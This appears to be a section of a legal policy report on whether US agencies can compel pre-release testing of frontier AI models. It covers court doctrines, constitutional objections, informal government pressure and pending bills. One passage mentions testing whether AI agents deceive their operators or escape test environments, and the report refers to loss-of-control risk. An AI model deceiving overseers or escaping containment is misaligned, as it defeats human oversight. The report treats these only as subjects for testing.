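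The letter could hold back the planned worldwide release. BIS regulations normally allow up to 90 days to resolve a license application, and the developer planned to launch in 30. The developer could still launch on day 30 to users it had verified as US persons, if it could build the verification checks in 25 days and end its foreign engineers' access to the weights.

A developer could legally refuse the test, but serving foreign customers without a licence would be illegal if Commerce is right that their access requires one. Executives who challenged Commerce's position by serving those customers anyway would risk prison.

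## How courts would judge a claimed power to compel testing

A developer that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers can sue to block the order without first violating it and risking prison. The Institute for Law & AI declines to predict how such lawsuits would end, because the outcome would depend heavily on exactly what the agency did.

Suppose the Commerce Department sends the example developer an order under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which authorizes demands for information. The order requires the developer to test whether its model can help with hacking or biological weapons, report the results, and give CAISI access to a version without safeguards. It also bars the developer from releasing the model until CAISI has finished. The developer sues on day 2 of its 30-day countdown and asks for a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant within days if the developer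 will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair.

The judge would start with the statute. If section 705 doesn't authorize the order, the developer wins, and the judge can avoid ruling on constitutional questions, as courts prefer to do when possible.

### Who decides what "information" means

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when the agency's reading is plausible. The case concerned a law that let a federal agency require fishing boats to carry observers. The agency had decided that the owners of herring boats should pay the observers, and the Court didn't settle who had to pay.

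Commerce could still argue that Congress left this decision to the executive branch, because section 705 lets the President judge what information is necessary. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate such decisions. A judge would probably accept Commerce's view that the government needs to know how good a model is at hacking. But the judge would decide independently whether "information" includes the results of experiments that nobody has run, because that is a question about what the word means.

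*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that an agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a judge if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. The consistency factor would count against Commerce, because it has mostly used section 705 to survey industries.

### Is model testing a major question?

The developer would also argue that Commerce needs especially clear permission for something this important. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had tried to push the country away from coal by relying on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that an agency claiming so much power must point to clear authorization from Congress, and that this phrase wasn't clear enough.

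The justices divided over the major questions doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Court held, six to three, that an emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not authorize President Trump's tariffs. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reject the tariffs. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

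In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky counts at least five justices, and probably six, who would apply the major questions doctrine only if a claimed power meets three conditions, or would not apply it at all. The power must be new under the statute, transform the agency's role, and have enormous economic and political importance.

Commerce's best argument is that a testing order is new but fails the other two conditions. Leading developers already test their models before release, so the order would add only some tests and a few weeks of staff time. That is far less than canceling $430 billion of student debt or requiring vaccination for 84 million workers, both of which the Court rejected as major. Commerce also knows the field, since it already evaluates frontier models through CAISI. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent treats a mismatch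 between an agency's action and its usual mission as a warning sign, and gives the example of a public health agency that tried to stop evictions.

Kavanaugh also discusses *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court let the health department require vaccination for millions of health care workers under a general power to set safety conditions. Commerce could also point out that it sent an order to one company and wrote no general rule. Squitieri's *Finding the Major Questions Doctrine* describes a view among some scholars that the doctrine should cover only actions that resemble legislation, which would exclude many individual orders.

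Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that approval regulation, in which a company needs permission to release a model, would raise a major question. They cite private investment in AI of more than $100 billion in 2024. Their view is persuasive for this order because the ban on release would turn a department that surveys industry into one that decides which models Americans can buy. The developer would also argue that in an industry with perhaps six leading companies, sending each one a letter has the same effect as issuing a rule.

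If Commerce dropped the ban on release and ordered only the tests, it would have a respectable argument that the doctrine doesn't apply, but it would probably still lose. All six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority joined a section of the opinion that doesn't depend on the doctrine. The emergency law gave the President nine powers, such as to investigate, block and prohibit, but imposing tariffs wasn't one of them, and Congress had expressly authorized tariffs in other laws. The developer could make nearly the same argument about testing. Section 705 covers reports, records, testimony and inspection, but not testing, which Congress has expressly authorized for chemicals and aircraft.

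Congress could solve this problem by passing a clear statute. Mark and Scher think the statute wouldn't have to specify each policy, as long as its wording plainly covered what the agency did.

### Do judges relax the rule for national security?

Commerce would argue that a model able to attack power companies is a matter of national security, an area where Congress deliberately gives the President broad powers. Kavanaugh took this view of foreign affairs in his dissent in the tariff case. He noted that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and he would not have done so there.

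Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes, writing, "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." But his reasoning on foreign affairs was narrower. He stressed that the Constitution gives the power over tariffs to Congress alone, and he left aside other powers that affect foreign relations. Commerce could try to argue that the doctrine doesn't apply to those other powers. It would need two votes in addition to the three sympathetic dissenters.

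According to Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Gorsuch's version of the major questions doctrine depends on whether the President would have any constitutional power of his own without the statute. He had none over tariffs, but as commander in chief he may have some over military technology. Del Terzo thinks this could protect export controls on chips with clear military uses, but that controls on civilian technology look more vulnerable. Barrett would instead look at the whole context, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

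An order about the release of a commercial model to American customers seems unlikely to qualify for special treatment under any of these views. Its connection to foreign affairs is weak, and the Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills even during a war. Even Kavanaugh relied heavily on history, including President Nixon's 1971 tariffs under similar wording. Commerce has no comparable history of ordering companies to test software. An export letter would be easier to defend on this ground, although the government would still have to show that something was exported.

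### Speech: weights, answers and delay

If the judge found authority in the statute, or if Congress supplied it, the developer would argue that the testing requirement was unconstitutional, probably starting with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The leading cases on software concern encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code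 does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Mark and Scher think these cases probably protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not its weights. People don't use billions of learned numbers to communicate with colleagues. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling. But a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, described in Lawfare, warned that courts might apply the First Amendment to export controls on publishing weights. That argument would help a company that wants to put its weights online. The example developer keeps its weights secret, and letting CAISI test them wouldn't stop it from publishing anything.

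The better First Amendment argument is that the Constitution protects the model's answers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) and Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) both argue that it protects all or at least many of them. Mark and Scher mostly agree, though they don't treat the model itself as a speaker. A person who uses a model to write something is still speaking, and readers have a right to receive speech whoever produced it. According to Lyons, the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a model's output is speech, and the parties settled before it had to decide.

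If a model's answers are speech, the ban on release resembles a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The developer could also quote the White House, which, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*, has said that overseeing all new models would chill speech.

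Commerce's strongest reply is that it is regulating what the software does, such as breaking into a hospital's network, and not the ideas it expresses. Courts have often accepted this argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, even though it considered the program partly speech.

The reply works less well for the biology test, in which officials would read the model's answers and object to their content. Mark and Scher accept that a court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training, even in peaceful ways to settle disputes,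 and didn't require proof of an imminent attack. Under that precedent, a narrow test for instructions on making a virus has a good chance of being upheld, though a test for misinformation would have very little.

Courts would also consider how the government delays a release. The government can sometimes require a permit before speech if it follows safeguards that the Supreme Court set out for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and later cases. The standards must be clear, the decision must be quick, a court must be able to review a refusal, and the government must justify that refusal. Commerce's hypothetical order would fail because it has no standard for passing and no deadline. A new statute could have both, but Congress would find it hard to write a clear standard if the threshold stayed classified, as the NSA's hacking benchmark is today.

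An order to run tests, without any delay to release, wouldn't be a prior restraint at all.

### Is a forced report compelled speech?

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and the developer would object on that ground to writing the report. The outcome would depend largely on which legal standard the court applies. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Most disclosure laws meet that standard. Stricter standards apply if the court thinks the information is controversial or isn't commercial speech.

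*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) shows how unsettled this has become. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he also declined to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win. The case is on appeal at the Ninth Circuit, which has already blocked two other California laws. One made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and the other made online services assess the risks their products pose to children.

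Commerce would answer that it is ordering companies to report test results privately, not to make public statements, and that companies have filed compulsory reports with federal agencies for generations. This answer is strong but perhaps incomplete. Confidentiality was not enough to save California's law on children's risks, which had companies give their assessments to the state attorney general on request. The judges seem to have been troubled that companies had to give opinions about harmful content.

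Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgments. A developer would struggle to object to reporting that its model completed 20 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, but would have a much better case against an order to explain how its model might damage democracy. A clear statute can't remove this objection, but Congress can mostly avoid it by choosing the questions carefully.

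### Can officials inspect a model without a judge?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects businesses as well as homes. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that officials conduct a search if they physically intrude on protected property to get information, or if they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Three weeks of CAISI probing an unreleased model would almost certainly be a search. It is less clear whether copying the weights would be a seizure, because a seizure means interfering meaningfully with someone's possession of property, and the developer would still have the original.

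Under *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the workplace-safety case, CAISI would normally need a warrant if the developer turned it away. But the Supreme Court made that warrant fairly easy to get. The safety agency didn't have to suspect a violation if it could show that it had picked the business under a neutral plan. An agency could meet that standard for AI by inspecting every model above a stated level of ability. But it couldn't use this kind of warrant as a shortcut in a criminal investigation. Inside Privacy's *Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* describes a 2025 case in which a judge refused to issue one for an immigration raid on a workplace.

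Commerce's best reply is that courts allow some regulatory inspections without a warrant. Hans (2018) traces how this exception for "administrative searches" developed over half a century. It covers industries that have been regulated so closely for so long that nobody in them can expect much privacy. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), however, the Supreme Court counted only four such industries: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. The Court declined to add hotels, so it would surely not add frontier developers, which no federal agency has ever licensed.

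*Patel* also sets the minimum requirement for demands to see business records. Los Angeles let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot and made refusal punishable by jail. The Court held that the hotel owner must first have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Fifth Circuit (2025) applied the same principle to a Texas law that let the state attorney general demand records immediately from Spirit, a supplier to Boeing. It agreed that the law was invalid as the trial court had understood it, but the Texas Supreme Court had since interpreted the law to allow review before compliance.

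This objection is more likely to delay a test than prevent it. Commerce could use a subpoena for the developer's records and a warrant for the inspection, and Congress could write a fast hearing into a new law. But if a company is 28 days from launch, a delay may be enough to let it release the model untested.

A testing requirement would raise a further problem if it gave the government access to customers' conversations. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud companies to give the government access to users' data may be an unconstitutional search, especially if the users have encrypted it. A test of an unreleased model can avoid this problem because the model has no customers yet.

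### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Monsanto*, which treated trade secrets as property, a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency using and disclosing its test data. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking if the company had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality. Disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the law was not a taking, because the company knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell pesticides.

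The developer would also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the Supreme Court treated this as a taking even though the visits were temporary. Making the developer admit CAISI's staff to its offices for three weeks looks similar. If the staff tested the model over the internet, the comparison would be weaker, because *Cedar Point* is about physically entering land.

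Commerce would answer that *Cedar Point* still allows health and safety inspections, including those that a business accepts in exchange for a license. That exception fits a licensing law much better than it fits section 705, which gives the developer nothing in return. It also isn't clear that permission to release a model is a benefit the government can trade. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that permission to sell raisins was not such a benefit, and Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide. Frontier developers have publicly warned that their own products could be dangerous, so a court would probably treat models more like pesticides than raisins.

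A licensing law would weaken the property claim and strengthen the prior restraint claim. Of the two, Congress should worry more about the prior restraint claim, because courts normally respond to a taking by awarding money afterward rather than by stopping the government. The market value of three weeks' confidential access may be small, though the award could be much larger if the government published the developer's secrets.

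### What a clear statute wouldn't settle

Even if a new act gave an agency the power to compel testing, the agency would still have to use that power reasonably. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. Mark and Scher worry that this standard is a poor fit for AI, because a sensible measure of danger can become outdated within months.

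The ordinary rulemaking process is also slow. By their account, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the final version can need another 90 days of review. Several generations of models could come out in that time. Congress can shorten or waive these steps, and agencies can skip public comment for good cause, as they did after the September 11 attacks when they barred people who posed security risks from holding pilots' licenses.

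The choice of regulator could itself prompt a lawsuit. Some politicians and executives want an industry-run body like FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raises constitutional objections to that idea. A government agency would avoid at least the objection that private people are exercising public power.

### A request with a threat behind it

So far this section has covered formal orders, which a developer can challenge in court. In 2026, however, the government mostly made requests. Officials can lawfully ask, argue and criticize, but at some point a request backed by a threat becomes coercion.

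The Supreme Court drew that distinction in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done in response. The distributor stopped selling the books. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the Court held that his compliance wasn't voluntary and that the scheme was unconstitutional.

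In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court (2024) applied the same rule to Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York. According to the NRA, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the NRA had a valid claim if this was true. A plaintiff must show conduct that someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action "in order to punish or suppress speech", according to the summary published by FindLaw. Many appeals courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences, according to the Congressional Research Service.

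OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is a good test of these factors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's request "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The government approved a broad release by July 8. The recent export order against Anthropic would help OpenAI show that it felt threatened, but no threat to OpenAI itself has been made public, so a judge would want to know what officials said on the phone.

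Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, concludes that companies that refuse these "pseudo-voluntary" tests will likely face retaliation. A company that could prove retaliation would have a strong basis for a lawsuit. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and an official who wants to measure a model's hacking ability may not be trying to suppress speech. The developer would have to show that delaying its model suppresses speech, which again raises the unsettled question of whether a model's answers are speech. Its case would be far easier if officials had threatened it for criticizing the President or for producing answers they disliked.

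A threat to use a power lawfully is also different from a threat to abuse it. If Commerce could properly require an export license for the model, an official can say so. If the official offers to overlook the license requirement in return for an unrelated favor, the conversation starts to resemble the one with Lloyd's.

Without a speech claim, the developer may have nothing to challenge. Companies can generally sue over an agency's action only once it is final, and a phone call usually doesn't count as final action. Londoño calls the informal process "essentially undisputable" and considers it worse than formal licensing for that reason. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) made a related argument in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, before the President signed the June order. They supported a written voluntary process because the alternative was government access through back channels, on terms officials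 would set case by case.

### Why companies seldom sue

Even a company with a good case has reasons to stay out of court. The NRA won unanimously at the Supreme Court in 2024 and still got no damages from Vullo. On remand, the Second Circuit gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kruzel reported for Reuters that the court said reasonable officials wouldn't have known "for certain" that her conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026).

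Suing federal officials personally is harder still. Vullo worked for a state, and the civil rights law the NRA used doesn't normally apply to federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people claim damages from federal officers who retaliate against them for their speech. A developer could still ask for an injunction, but only while the pressure continued. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the Anthropic order, for example, ended without a ruling when the company got its access back.

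A developer may also hesitate to sue because it will have to keep dealing with the government. It may want an export license, a federal contract or help against foreign spies, and a lawsuit could expose its safety records to journalists and competitors. Nobody challenged President Biden's reporting requirement in court before President Trump rescinded it. Anthropic sued the Pentagon only after losing its contracts there, and it got out of the export order by negotiating.

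Suppose the example developer never receives the order it was preparing to fight. Instead, an official calls on day 5, asks for three weeks of testing, and says it was unfortunate that Anthropic had to shut down its models. The developer's lawyers might advise that the government couldn't lawfully require the test and that the call may well have been coercive. But a lawsuit could easily last into the following year, while testing that started on day 6 would finish on day 27, three days before the launch.

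## What the bills before Congress would add

In 2025 and 2026, members of both parties proposed several bills that would replace such phone calls with a written procedure. None had become law by early December 2026. The bills are also some evidence that agencies lack the powers they would grant, because members seldom draft a new power for an agency that plainly has it already. This evidence is not conclusive, since sponsors sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about an existing power.

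The mildest bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), directs CAISI to write voluntary testing standards, so the example developer could still refuse a test. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, want to use the bill to establish CAISI in law. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, who would oversee evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would similarly create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. A Commerce Secretary could no longer close the office at will.

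### Compulsory testing and compulsory access

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would make the most powerful developers submit their models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program, which would cover any developer whose system crossed a threshold of computing power.

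The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers to disclose material such as code, training data and model weights, according to LegisTrack (2025). The security company ObjectSecurity says the bill's tests would include red-teaming and would sometimes be classified. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

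As these accounts describe it, the ban depends on whether the developer cooperates. A developer that handed over everything could apparently release a model that had tested badly. That fits the purpose given in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which is to supply Congress with data for later decisions. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. Even nationalization is among the options for managing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns about that danger.)

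The Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061), from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, would instead make something like the June executive order compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* reports that developers of covered frontier models would have to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. The government could not withhold approval or require the company to fix anything. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) calls this a mandatory secure testing environment. The example developer, with 30 days until launch, would have to give the NSA access by day 9.

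Warner's later Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would require access 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on the Senate floor on September 29, 2026. On the example developer's schedule, that deadline would have passed two weeks before the countdown began, so a company would have to plan for the review while still training the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they reworked its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which relies mainly on private firms to check developers.

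The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any fine-tuning. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it, and so could not extend the bill to a dangerous model that was trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

A developer's duties would depend on its size, measured over the previous three years:

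- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time of release, and would tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a private verifier licensed by the Under Secretary.

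The bill comes closest to ordering tests in its requirements for the developer's framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether each model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it uses the results to decide on release. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. Since the developer must comply with its published framework, skipping the assessment would be a violation.

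The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control.

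The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes an ordinary penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. It also describes a separate emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

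No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been the law in June, Anthropic could have argued that Lutnick had to use the emergency procedure, but he could have answered that his letter rested on a different ground, the risk of foreign military-intelligence use. The clause would therefore discourage improvised orders but not prevent them.

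Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, though he still saw flaws. One practical flaw is that the bill authorizes no money or hiring for its new office, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The Under Secretary would still have to write the main rules within 180 days. These terms are from the bill as introduced, and Trahan proposed revisions on November 19.

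### Outlines and drafts

That same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would also let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Maloy wants an "outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The sponsors were still taking advice on the wording.

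Senate leaders have also discussed letting the government block releases. In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the draft. It would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had published no text.

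Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of those talks. In October she published principles that go well beyond S. 3952, the voluntary bill she co-sponsored earlier in the year. Under the principles, NIST would set standards, and government and outside testers would continuously test the covered models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide said later negotiations would determine the penalties, which could include criminal ones.

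| Proposal | Who tests? | Which models? | When? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Any the developer offers | By agreement | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department | Those above a computing threshold | Before release | Yes, if the developer doesn't comply |
| Warner, S. 5061 | NSA | Covered frontier models | Access 21 days before release | No |
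| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with private checks on larger companies | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Ongoing for the largest developers | Yes, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Details not settled, but with outside checks | Frontier models | Before wide use | Yes, in an emergency |
| Senate draft | In dispute | The most advanced models | Not settled | Yes, subject to court challenge |
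| Cantwell's principles | Government and outside testers | Those under NIST's standards | Continuously | Not settled |

Two other bills address the danger by means other than routine testing. A bill led by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

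### Who should do the testing?

Each choice of agency has advantages. Commerce already has CAISI, which has experience testing frontier models. The Energy Department has nuclear weapons experts and is used to handling secrets. The NSA is probably the best judge of whether a model is good at hacking, but developers may not want to show an intelligence agency their unreleased products, and their foreign customers may object even more.

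Cruz has said he would like a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call. It isn't clear whether he means private evaluators or an official panel. Rasser, who criticized the June export order, wants a new statutory agency for AI security reviews, with safeguards against industry influence and enough money to do the work.

The dispute over private testers matters more than the choice of department. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits against government standards. The FRONTIER Act would meet much of that demand, but the companies would pay their own auditors, and an auditor that depends on five or six customers has an obvious reason not to upset them.

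To prevent conflicts of interest, the bill would bar an auditor and a developer from having any financial interest in each other beyond payment for the audit. The Under Secretary could license only verifiers that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and would have to revoke a license if a material change compromised that independence. The Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year. These protections are sensible, but a regulator would have to enforce them actively, and the bill gives it no budget.

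Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology makes a good case for government testers in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, her analysis of a legislative proposal from OpenAI. Private assessors would have to build an industry from scratch. She argues that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The team would still need access to models, better methods and staff with the right skills, much of which is now inside the companies. CAISI's small budget won't let it hire many people whom OpenAI also wants.

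Cantwell's aide suggested dividing the testing by subject. Officials with national security expertise would test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside specialists might test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This seems the most practical of the proposals because it would keep the most dangerous information among people cleared to see it and wouldn't require one office to hire experts in every subject.

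### Should the tester be able to stop a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published legislative proposals in June 2026, and they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI wants a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposes testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

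OpenAI's approach limits the damage a slow or biased evaluator can do. It also gives officials information they can't demand today, which they could pass to hospitals and power companies before launch. But Khan observes that the strength of the evaluation would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time. If several companies released models in the same month, some might ship untested.

A power to block releases would address the case that most worries people, in which a company launches a model even though a test found something terrible. But it requires much better tests, because a false alarm would keep a useful product from the public. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or a model's progress toward improving itself. An AI regulator would therefore sometimes have to block a product based on tests that its own experts disputed, whereas an aircraft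 regulator knows fairly well what a safe wing looks like.

The political objection is at least as serious. An administration could use a release gate to delay a company it disliked or to extract concessions unrelated to safety. Rasser expects critics to say that any review agency would be captured by industry or politicized by whoever was in power. He answers that the June episode shows that having no defined process is more dangerous, because one company's unvalidated claim helped shut down another's models. He would rather Congress design an institution better protected from such pressure.

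Rasser is right that improvised orders are easier to abuse. A statute can require written reasons, a deadline and a hearing, and the June letter came with none of these. But a pre-release requirement would apply to every new frontier model, so officials would have many more chances to misuse it. Creating a new agency also wouldn't remove existing powers unless Congress limited them, and a hostile administration could use whichever powers were more convenient.

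The FRONTIER Act is a reasonable compromise on this point because companies could sell a model without permission, and the government would have to prove its case to keep one off the market. Its weakness is that the Commerce Secretary would both appoint the Under Secretary and issue the emergency orders. The bill would constrain the official who signed the June letter without putting anyone more independent in charge.

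### A minimum for the states or a replacement

Much of the fight over these bills is about state frontier-AI laws. The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many companies want one national rule so that they don't have to follow different state rules. It also quotes Chip Roy, a conservative House Republican, calling the idea a "non-starter".

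Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, objecting that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. He argued that states have often acted on technology while Congress stalled. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), considered the draft the best federal framework yet but thought its ban on state laws made it harmful overall.

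The sponsors narrowed the ban in July. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the ban, and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The SAFE AI Act would set only a federal minimum, leaving states free to go further.

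Timing may matter as much as scope. Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, neither will apply for a time. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because it would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, while Trahan's summary mentions no matching delay for the ban on new state duties. Congress could easily fix this by starting the ban only once the federal rules are in force.

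### What happens in January 2027

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed expires when the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but reintroduced bills start again in committee. Few of the current bills have got past that stage. S. 2938's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

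Control of Congress also changes in January, so different members will decide which bills get hearings. The change should matter less for the FRONTIER Act than for most bills, since three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it. Cantwell's principles could matter more than they did in October. Before the midterm elections, Roll Call noted that the principles might set the tone for her return as committee chair if Democrats won the Senate.

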